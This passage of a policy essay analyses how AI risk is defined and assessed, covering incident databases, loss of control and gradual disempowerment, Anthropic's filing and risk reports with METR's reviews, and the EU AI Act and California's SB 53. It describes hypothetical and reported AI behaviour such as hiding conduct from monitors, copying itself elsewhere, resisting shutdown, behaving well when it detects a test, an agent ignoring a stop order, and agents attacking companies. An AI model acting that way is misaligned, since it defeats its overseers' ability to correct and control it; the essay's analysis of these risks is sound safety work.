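Databases of AI incidents could in principle show how often the people harmed are non-users. Golpayegani and colleagues review several schemes for classifying these incidents. The AIAAIC repository holds more than 2,200 incidents drawn from media coverage and records impacts on individuals, society, the environment and providers. A framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, links each harm to whoever suffered it and separates actual from potential harm. Another scheme covers a system's goals, its technology and the technical causes of its failure, which helps engineers but doesn't identify who was harmed.

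Some of the data needed to count injured non-users exists, but there doesn't seem to be a reliable published figure for their share of all the injured. Even a careful count would be hard to interpret. The Grok episode could count as one incident, although it involved millions of images, and a harm that builds up over ten years may never produce an incident. Databases that rely on news reports also tend to miss people whose stories never reach a journalist. News coverage often focuses on the company, and so does the headline of the OECD's Grok entry, which is about SpaceX's legal and reputational troubles.

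### Whether consultation can find these people

Defenders of the management standards can reply that ISO already tells organisations to consult stakeholders. Someone who knows the situation of future victims can speak for them, so a company doesn't need to identify every one. An organisation that supports victims of image abuse could have told xAI what users would do with a public image editor. The danger was well known, since one website hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

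I think this reply is right about finding people, but finding them doesn't ensure that anyone acts on what they say. In Southaven, officials held a public hearing on xAI's permit and approved it three weeks later, which the residents' lawyers call "an absurdly short timeline". The regulator may have had good answers to the objections, but finding the neighbours would not have solved their problem, because officials already knew about them.

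*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) gives some support to this concern. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed researchers and practitioners, and found that projects more often consulted people than gave them real power over a system's design. These projects had set out to involve people, so ordinary commercial development may well give people even less power.

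Consultation is least useful when many companies cause a harm together. If one of the 20 companies in the example asked a random sample of citizens about its recording tool, they might well tell the company to stop. The company could correctly reply that stopping on its own wouldn't save them any checks.

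## Loss of control of AI systems

The country in the last example could at least ban the tools for making fake recordings once it noticed the harm. People who had lost control of their AI systems might have no such remedy. The harm would fall on nearly everyone, and few of them would have had a say in the objectives of the organisations that caused it.

### What counts as losing control

In February 2026 an international panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the second International AI Safety Report. The panel treats loss of control as a hypothetical risk. ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarises the panel's scenario as one where at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is expensive or even impossible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can follow to show that they comply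 with the AI Act, defines the risk more broadly, as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

Suppose a bank's AI agent ignores an instruction to stop and keeps moving money for an hour, until an engineer cuts off its access. Nobody could reliably shut it down during that hour, so the case fits the code's wording. But it doesn't fit the panel's definition, because the bank regained control quickly and cheaply.

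Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found a wide variety of definitions of loss of control in use and proposed three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. *Q&A* (2026), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a model that departs from its authorised constraints until a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". Somebody has to authorise the constraints and decide which outcomes are undesired, but none of these definitions requires this to be a company or depends on whether the company met its objectives.

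### Sudden and gradual loss

In the sudden version of loss of control, a model might hide its behaviour from the people monitoring it, copy itself to computers elsewhere and resist being shut down. Much of the safety work at AI companies concerns this version.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss of control. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so people who are treated badly can strike, leave or refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over this work, institutions lose a reason to respond to people, even if nobody wishes them harm and no AI system disobeys an instruction. The changes also reinforce each other. Companies that have automated their work can spend more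 on lobbying, and a government that depends less on workers has less reason to resist that lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent.

Suppose a government raises 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, and 1,000 employers of equal size replace nearly all their staff with AI. The government raises taxes on profits to keep its total revenue the same, but taxes on wages now supply only 6% of it, so workers have lost most of their power to cut off the state's income. Each employer lowered the share by 0.054 percentage points, and because it reduced its costs and met all its objectives, its risk assessor would have recorded a positive deviation, if anything.

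An economist could add up the many small losses that the fake recordings cause individuals. By contrast, the former workers here might even have higher incomes if the government shared out the new tax revenue, but they would lose the means to insist that it keep doing so.

Gradual loss of control can also make a sudden loss more likely. IST describes this pattern with Hemingway's line about bankruptcy, "Gradually, and then suddenly", and Apollo Research has studied how society could reach a "state of vulnerability". For example, a power company that had dismissed everyone who could run the grid by hand could no longer switch off the AI running it, however badly the AI behaved.

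### The argument that no deployer's objectives cover it

A deployer could record loss of control as a risk, but one reason to expect that it won't is that an organisation can't lose more than everything it has. This limits what victims can collect, as the formula for returned costs showed, and it also distorts how the organisation compares dangers. Suppose a company wants to make a profit and stay in business, and can run its agents in two ways. Plan A carries a 1% yearly chance of a lawsuit that bankrupts the company. Plan B carries a 0.8% yearly chance that the agents escape everyone's control and ruin the company along with much of the world. Measured against the company's objectives, plan B carries less risk, because the company would lose the same amount in either case and is less likely to lose it under plan B.

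The danger may also arise inside a developer before anyone else uses the model. A bank can't assess a model it doesn't know exists. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that misalignment is less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use of Claude models than through the company's own use. Customers' assessments may therefore come too late, but a developer that uses its own model at work is also its deployer and is in a position to assess the risk itself.

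In a gradual loss of control, many deployers cause the harm together, as with the fake recordings. An employer that kept all its staff would preserve only 0.054 points of the wage share and would probably lose business to its competitors.

The argument's weakest premise is that nobody would be left after a complete loss of control to compare the result with the objectives. Assessors work from forecasts, so they can record a 0.8% chance of an event that no one would survive. But nobody could learn from such an event afterwards, and ISO's process relies on review after things go wrong. In a gradual loss of control, people would still be there, but their standards might have changed. Kulveit and colleagues include culture among the things AI could come to shape, and a population that had followed AI advice for 20 years might not notice that anything was missing.

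A deployer with ordinary commercial objectives will probably leave loss of control out of its risk assessment, or rate it no worse than bankruptcy. But the management definition of risk allows an organisation to adopt a better objective.

### Developers that adopt the objective

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks in 2025 that cover models that could undermine human control, and Anthropic has written a related aim into its charter. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance this purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects.

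This answers the problem of ruin well. A company with that purpose would find plan B far worse than plan A, because loss of control might do great damage to humanity, while bankruptcy does little. This answer also covers danger inside the developer, because the objective is the developer's.

But the duty to balance interests doesn't specify how much weight each one gets. Delaware law lets only stockholders sue to enforce it, which excludes the rest of humanity. In a listed company, those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. At that price, a group of investors with about 20,600 shares could have sued.

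Control of Anthropic may matter more than lawsuits. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, but a company belonging to the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On that reading, Anthropic's commercial survival depends on the activity that could make its models hard to control. Anthropic delayed training in November for the sake of safety, but nobody outside the company can tell how much more it would give up.

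The objective does little about gradual disempowerment. A developer can withhold a model it can't control, but the 1,000 employers in the example use models that work as intended. The three threat models in Anthropic's August report cover misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not people losing influence because AI works well.

### One company's danger in two documents

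US securities law requires a company that sells shares to tell buyers what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. Several of the risk factors in Anthropic's filing concern loss of control, as does its August risk report, which the company wrote for a different purpose.

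| Danger | Share filing (October 2026) | Risk report (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models misbehave in the company's own work | They could undermine its research and operate outside its "intended controls" | Safeguards will probably prevent irreversible catastrophe from known faults |
| Models conceal their aims | The company may become less able to measure alignment | Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is very unlikely |
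| AI speeds up AI research | Progress could outrun safeguards and hurt the business | Catastrophic risk is low |

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning to investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic discloses this harm to the world because of what it could do to the company. For instance, if models develop too fast for its safety measures, Anthropic expects safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

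In its February 2026 sabotage report, Anthropic says that models writing critical code for powerful organisations might manipulate decisions or plant security weaknesses, and so "significantly raise the risk of future catastrophic outcomes from AI". It describes this danger without reference to its own finances. Anthropic rated the overall risk at the time as "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

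As with SpaceX's warnings about Grok, it would be unfair to blame Anthropic for writing a prospectus for investors. People who bought shares at the offer price of $83 could lose at most $83 a share, whether a competitor or a catastrophe ruined the company. A catastrophe could also harm them personally, but that harm would not be an investment loss. The filing is the more comprehensive document in one respect, because Anthropic warns that an accident with another developer's model could provoke a backlash against the whole industry.

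Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". Anthropic's risk reports already provide part of this for catastrophes, but neither they nor the filing are much help to most of the people in Chakravorti's own register of AI harms, such as someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, or a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material.

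### METR's criticism of the risk report

A company's claims about risk to the world are more credible if someone else can check them. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

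The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. This matters for loss of control because faster research leaves a company less time to find out whether it can control each new model. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

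The difference between the public and private wording matters because readers could learn only from the private version that Anthropic might already have passed the mark. The numerical difference, between 1.97 and 2, has no practical importance for safety.

METR's own estimate is uncertain too. In its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in an amended share filing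 that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Faster progress by other developers would be bad for Anthropic and possibly for everyone else, so it is hard to tell whose interests the redactions serve. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

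The earlier reviews were similar. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk described in the February report was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

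METR's criticism is therefore about how close the models were to a threshold that Anthropic had chosen, measured and reported on itself. METR has not accused Anthropic of hiding a high risk.

### How the law defines the danger

Legislators can't rely on a company's objectives to define a danger that the company might overlook. Similarly, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes ISO 31000 as less relevant to advanced AI because the standard is mainly about managing organisations, whereas the risk extends to society at large.

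Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the models. The code of practice names four such risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers should also look for others, and the code mentions concentration of power as a possible one.

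California's SB 53 uses the narrower and more precise term "catastrophic risk" for a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

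Four hypothetical cases show where these definitions stop.

| Case | Systemic risk (AI Act) | Catastrophic risk (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| A model on sale in the EU and California escapes control and does $2 billion of property damage | Yes | Yes |
| A model that a developer uses only for its own research does the same | Doubtful | Yes |
| Frontier models kill 10 people in each of 100 separate incidents | Probably | No |
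| 1,000 employers erode people's influence with ordinary AI | Probably not | No |

The second case is doubtful in the EU because providers' duties depend on placing a model on the market. A recital to the AI Act suggests that purely internal use doesn't count if it isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that research on the next model is essential to a future product, but it isn't clear that this is right. SB 53 handles this case much better because its definition covers development and internal use, and large developers must send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

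In the third case, 1,000 people die, but no incident comes near the threshold of 50. A threshold for single incidents makes sense for explosions and cyberattacks and gives companies a fairly clear rule, but it works badly when a fault does moderate damage in many places.

Neither definition fits the employers' case well, because there is no incident, nobody need be injured, and lost influence isn't property damage. The AI Act comes closer because it refers to "society as a whole", but it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, and employers could automate a great deal with older ones. A legislature could write a broader definition, but it would then have to decide which company was responsible for 0.054 percentage points of a change in who pays for the state.

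### Estimating a risk that has no past cases

An insurer can estimate next year's house fires from last year's, but there are no past cases of loss of control, in the international panel's sense, to estimate from. The absence of cases is weak evidence that the risk is low. If ten developers each had a 9.5% chance of losing control every year, there would still be a one in 20 chance of no cases in three years. Three years without a case therefore rules out only very high probabilities, and is even weaker evidence about next year's models, which will be more capable.

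Analysts break the danger into steps. Touzet and colleagues call this risk modelling. They divide it into building scenarios, which trace a path from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. They recommend borrowing methods from industries such as nuclear power. Engineers in these industries may start from a disaster and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, or start from a fault and follow what happens if each safeguard works or fails.

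A simple model of a sudden loss of control inside a developer might use these invented figures for one year:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| The company uses a model that would undermine control if it could | 10% |
| Monitoring misses the behaviour | 20% |
| The model copies itself to outside computers | 10% |
| Nobody can shut it down in time | 5% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Where analysts have no data, they can ask experts to estimate the probabilities, preferably after training them to judge how reliable their own estimates are. The analysts can then run a computer simulation thousands of times with different values from each expert's range to see how much the result varies.

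The estimate depends heavily on the figures in the table. If every figure were three times too low, the true chance of disaster would be about one in 120, and if every figure were three times too high, it would be about one in 810,000. The steps may also be related. A model clever enough to fool the monitoring would probably be good at escaping and avoiding shutdown, so the last two figures might be 50% each. The chance of disaster would then be one in 200, which is 50 times the original estimate. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

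Tests can improve some of the figures. Suppose the experts' 20% estimate of the chance that monitoring misses bad behaviour carries about as much weight as ten tests with two misses. The company then plants 50 examples of bad behaviour, and the monitoring misses two. Combining the results gives four misses in 60, or about 6.7%, and the overall chance falls to one in 30,000. This assumes that the planted examples resemble what a deceptive model would do. Anthropic's August report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that detects a test may behave well during it.

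Such a model is mainly useful for showing where safeguards would help and where experts disagree. Halving any one of the four figures halves the total, so a company can compare the cost of better monitoring with the cost of a faster shutdown. The analysis can't include a path that nobody has thought of, and the final figure isn't an observed frequency. Touzet and colleagues warn against giving numbers too much weight because they look precise. They also find that industries facing catastrophic hazards combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. Such guarantees are hard to obtain for AI because developers don't fully understand how their models work.

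Gradual disempowerment is harder to model this way because it has no obvious starting event and no safeguard that fails. A method described by Touzet and colleagues, which models a system as a set of controllers and the feedback they receive, might suit it better. Analysts use it to find ways control can fail even though every component works. They could treat voters and workers as controllers of a government and ask what happens when their feedback weakens. This would describe the mechanism but wouldn't give a probability.

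### The sceptics' case

Some experts think loss of control is too unlikely for these gaps to matter much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people confuse what AI can do with the power they give it. A model may plan very well and still have no access to a bank account or a power station. Organisations can limit its permissions, require approval for risky actions and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other dangerous machinery. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid products they can't control, and most organisations are slow to change how they work, which gives them time to correct mistakes.

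The evidence that models would try to escape control may be weaker than it looks. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that researchers in both fields relied too much on anecdotes and were quick to see human motives in their subjects. A model that lies in an artificial test may be following hints in the test.

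OpenAI's agents attacked real companies in the summer of 2026, so harmful behaviour is no longer confined to artificial tests. Sceptics can fairly say that the damage was minimal, but the attacks count against the idea that commercial incentives are enough to prevent such behaviour, since OpenAI had strong reasons to prevent them and didn't. Limits on models' permissions are also less reassuring when models write much of a developer's code and do a growing share of its safety research, as Anthropic reports in its filing.

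Sceptics have a better argument, which is that no one can check the probabilities. Suppose a loss of control would kill all eight billion people. At one chance in 10,000 a year, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year, not far below the 1.2 million people who die on the world's roads. With the ranges from the example, it could be anything from about 10,000 to 65 million. These figures come from four guesses, whereas the road figure comes from police and hospital records. A definition that multiplies probability by severity could therefore lead a government to spend enormous sums, or give up useful medicines and cheaper services, because of guesses.

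This is a good reason not to base policy on the final figure alone, but it isn't evidence that the figure is low. Experts who know the models well differ widely. Anthropic rates the risk from its current models as low, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI eventually destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods, but they suggest that a sceptic who accepts today's low rating still has to assess the risk from later models.

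Doubts about gradual disempowerment are different, because most of its steps involve familiar technology and ordinary business decisions. Sceptics can point to pensioners, who do little paid work but still have considerable political influence in many democracies because they vote. Citizens could also use AI to monitor their government and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries whose governments still need workers. States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross finds that oil helps autocrats stay in power, while its effect on established democracies is less clear. Norway has remained democratic with large oil revenues, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still taxes wages heavily.

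## Risk as the probability and severity of harm

The AI Act's rules on systemic risk cover only the most advanced models. For more ordinary systems, such as the bank's loan model, the Act relies on a definition of risk based on harm, which engineers had long used to judge product safety. Article 3(2) defines risk as the "combination of the probability of an occurrence ..." and the severity of that harm.

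### The parts of the definition

The wording comes almost unchanged from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to address safety in standards for products such as toys and machines. The guide defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as one in which a hazard can reach people, property or the environment. If a delivery robot drives along a pavement, its moving weight is the hazard, a pedestrian in its path is in a hazardous situation, and a broken ankle is the harm. Severity is how bad the consequences could be, and it doesn't have to be a number.

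The probability of harm depends partly on how often people are exposed to a hazard and whether they can avoid being hurt. Suppose the robot meets 200,000 pedestrians a year and fails to detect one in 10,000 of them. If half of those 20 people step aside in time, it hits ten a year. If the maker adds a bell and nine in ten step aside, it hits two, so the risk falls by 80% even though the sensors are no better.

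Guide 51 counts injury to people's health and damage to property or the environment as harm, no matter who is injured. This suits product safety, because a car with bad brakes can kill a pedestrian as easily as its driver. Under this definition, the injury to the pedestrian hit by the robot counts as harm even if the robot's maker never made her safety an objective.

A draft European standard on AI risk management keeps Guide 51's definition of risk but changes what counts as harm. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry that reproduces part of the draft, shows that the drafters added "interference with fundamental rights". They also removed damage to property and the environment, except where it can injure people or interfere with their rights. Interference doesn't require any loss, so under the draft, someone who reads your personal information without consent interferes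 with your privacy. Exam software that catches every cheat and raises no false alarms could therefore harm the honest students it monitors.

The draft also defines "affected", which the Act leaves undefined. The definition covers people on whom a system has an adverse impact, directly or indirectly, including when the system works as its provider intended. A woman in an altered photograph meets this definition whether or not she has an account with the company.

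### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the AI Act applies the definition to high-risk systems. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must update this assessment with what it learns once the system is on the market, and adopt measures to deal with the risks. Any residual risk must be acceptable, by criteria the provider largely sets itself.

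Suppose a software company finds that its loan model wrongly rejects many women who have taken career breaks, because the training data contained few of them. The company could collect better data, require a bank employee to review these applications, or warn banks about the problem. Under Article 9 it should first eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible, so it can't just warn banks if better data would solve the problem. It also has to test the model against measures and thresholds it chose beforehand.

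These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The loan model could therefore go on sale next year and not be subject to Article 9 for some time.

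### The dispute over standards

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated, gives the lack of finished standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, and the European Commission explains that public authorities then have to prove otherwise. How the standard defines "risk" therefore has legal consequences.

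In 2024 the European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), argued against relying on existing guidance on AI risk such as ISO/IEC 23894, although adopting it could have saved the EU time. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* found that international standards tended to protect the objectives of organisations using AI. It described "fundamental differences" between managing risks to those objectives and addressing the risks that AI poses to individuals, and recommended product safety standards as a better reference. ISO/IEC 23894 would have been ruled out anyway because, as the JRC noted, a document containing only guidance can't give anyone a presumption of conformity.

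The JRC's brief states the difference in only a few lines, but the two versions of the debt-collection caller illustrate it. A defender of ISO could answer that the European Data Protection Supervisor kept ISO's process and took its objective from the law, and that the Commission could have asked for a standard that did the same. But the Act already had its own definition of risk, so providers would have had to use the word in one sense for the standard and another for the law.

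The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the committee had declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO/IEC. The Commission also considers the "goals and definitions" of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires. CEN and CENELEC may still adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but they don't intend it to give a presumption of conformity with the Act.

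CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, states in its scope that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". A company can still use ISO 31000 for its own risks, but it would need a separate assessment of the risks to other people.

The drafters seem to have narrowed the scope in another way too. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described the draft as covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights with potential impacts on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large". It added that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The May draft's scope lists only health, safety and fundamental rights. Leaving out organisations follows the JRC's advice, but the May scope also leaves out society.

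### The draft's process and its progress

Under the draft, a provider starts with the system's intended purpose and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. It identifies hazards and the scenarios in which they could hurt someone, then estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the results with its criteria. If a risk is too high, the provider reduces it, choosing measures in a set order of preference, and tests whether they work. It then judges the remaining risks both individually and for the system as a whole, because risks that each seem acceptable could together do an unacceptable amount of harm. After release, the provider keeps collecting information and acts on it.

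Much of this would be familiar to someone who had used ISO 31000. The main difference is that the provider lists ways people could be harmed rather than ways it could miss its targets. The draft's one-page annex on ISO 31000 is informative, so it sets no requirements. The draft's binding definitions of risk and residual risk come from Guide 51, so a provider couldn't use the annex to justify assessing risks to its own objectives instead of harm to people.

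On 7 May 2026, CEN sent the draft out for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), took comments until 9 July, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the end of the German consultation. The result doesn't seem to be public yet. iTeh Standards lists a planned publication date of 30 March 2027.

A yes vote could make the text hard to change. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, after a positive enquiry, CEN and CENELEC will skip the final vote and leave comments for the next version. A no vote would not necessarily stop the standard. A related draft on quality management failed its enquiry in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. CEN and CENELEC still adopted it in July, and on 14 October it became the first harmonised standard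 for the Act (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). If the risk standard appears on time and the Commission again takes three months, providers will have about five months to apply it before December 2027.

Outsiders have had trouble following this work. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, one complainant asked the Commission for the minutes of the working group responsible for the risk standard and the affiliations of the committee's experts. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on 27 November. Even if a definition protects everyone a product can hurt, most of those people have no practical way to find out who wrote it.

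### The 1,000 people again

An assessor applying the harm-centred definition to version B of the debt-collection caller first has to decide whether a wrongful call is a harm. Lost sleep might count, because the Act's idea of health includes psychological health. Spending an evening looking for old bank statements probably doesn't damage health, but the firm has used inaccurate data about the person, which may interfere with their right to data protection. If it does, version B harms 1,000 people a year who owe nothing, while version A harms none.

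The assessor can therefore distinguish the two versions without asking about the firm's objectives. The firm also can't remove the harm from the assessment by forecasting it accurately, because near certainty increases the risk under this definition.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the probability of harm depends on which event the assessor has in mind, and that the Act doesn't specify one. If a system makes 100,000 calls a year and goes wrong in one out of 100, the probability of an error is 1% for a single call, but an error at some point in the year is almost certain.

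| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A particular call reaches someone who owes nothing | 1% |
| A particular resident of a country of 60 million gets a wrongful call this year | About 0.002% |
| At least one person gets a wrongful call this year | Practically 100% |
| More than 900 people do | About 99.9% |

All four figures describe the same calls. Suppose the firm uses a chart that labels anything below 5% "unlikely" and anything above 90% "almost certain", and it classes a wrongful call as a minor harm. An unlikely minor harm would probably be rated a low risk, while an almost certain one might require action. Whether the firm does anything about the 1,000 people could therefore depend on which event it chooses to assess.

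The same is true of rarer, more serious harm. If one in 500 wrongly pursued people became so anxious that they needed medical treatment, the chance of this happening would be 0.002% per call. But the firm should expect two such cases a year, with an 86% chance of at least one.

An assessor can avoid much of this confusion by reporting the expected number of people harmed, which is 1,000 a year whether the calculation starts from single calls or from residents. This number doesn't measure how serious the harm is, but it is harder to mistake for something negligible.

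### Combining probability and severity

Article 3(2) also doesn't explain how to combine probability with severity. The simplest method is to multiply them for each possible event and add up the results:

expected risk = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*),

where *P*(*E*) is the probability of event *E* and *s*(*E*) its severity. If one event can happen many times, the expected number of cases takes the place of the probability. The severity scores below are invented.

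| Harm from version B | Expected cases a year | Severity of each | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrongful call | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Anxiety that needs medical treatment | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| The caller reveals a woman's address to a violent former partner | 0.01 | 5,000 | 50 |

By this method, the wrongful calls make up 87% of the total, so the firm should deal with them first. Gasiola and colleagues object that an extremely severe harm can get a low expected risk score if it is improbable enough. Many people would think the firm should protect the woman's address before it worried about anyone's lost evening.

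A severity-first approach would do this. The assessor sets a severity threshold and estimates probabilities only for harms above it, which also saves work, since probabilities often take a lot of effort to estimate. With a threshold of 500, the firm would examine the danger to the woman and ignore the other two rows. A probability-first approach would start with the wrongful calls and might never examine the danger to her.

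Severity-first assessment therefore also misses some harms, including those to the 1,000 people. The firm could avoid this by treating a year of wrongful calls as one event with a severity of 1,000, which is above the threshold. So how an event is defined affects its severity as well as its probability.

Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a severity-first approach. They point to its ban on police use of real-time face recognition in public places, which has exceptions but doesn't depend on how likely harm is. They also note that the list of high-risk uses seems to reflect severity, and that a provider can cite low probability only afterwards, to argue that its system poses no significant risk. The ban is weaker evidence than it looks, because a camera that scans every face in a square interferes with the privacy of everyone there. The probability of interference is therefore close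 to 100%, and a legislature that simply multiplied probability by severity could also have banned it.

They combine this approach with a balancing analysis, in which a regulator also considers the benefits of the system's purpose, how far a rule would reduce the risk, and what the rule would cost providers, deployers and regulators. The exceptions in the Act support this part of their reading. For example, an employer may use AI to infer workers' emotions only for medical or safety reasons. The interference may be just as great in those cases, but the purpose is better.

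Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to make the debt-collection firm check every number. As before, the checks cost £50,000 a year and prevent £60,000 of harm, so the rule seems worthwhile. But if inspections cost the regulator another £15,000, the total cost is £65,000 and the regulator might decide not to impose the rule. The firm's costs still affect the decision, but the regulator has to weigh them against harm it has already counted.

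### Risk hacking

Under the Act, providers make some of these choices themselves. They assess their own high-risk systems, and in some cases they can declare that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation gives the lowest risk and so escapes regulation it should face. The debt-collection firm could do this without lying, by reporting a 1% chance of a minor harm and leaving out the number of calls.

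A company can also benefit from collecting little data. Version B's true error rate is 1%, so if the firm checks 50 of version B's calls, there is a 60% chance that it will find no mistakes. An assessor who relies only on observed frequencies would then estimate the probability of harm, and so the risk, at zero. One who starts by treating every error rate as equally likely would estimate the probability at about 2%. A cautious assessor might use the upper end of the range consistent with the sample, which is nearly 6%. If the law accepted the estimate of zero, the firm would have no reason to check more calls.

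Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. For version B, an assessment could then show the 1%, the near certainty and the 1,000 people together. This would help a regulator who read it, though the provider would still choose the severity scores. The Act itself also closes some of the gap, because a provider can't declare a listed system harmless if it profiles people, as the bank's loan model does.

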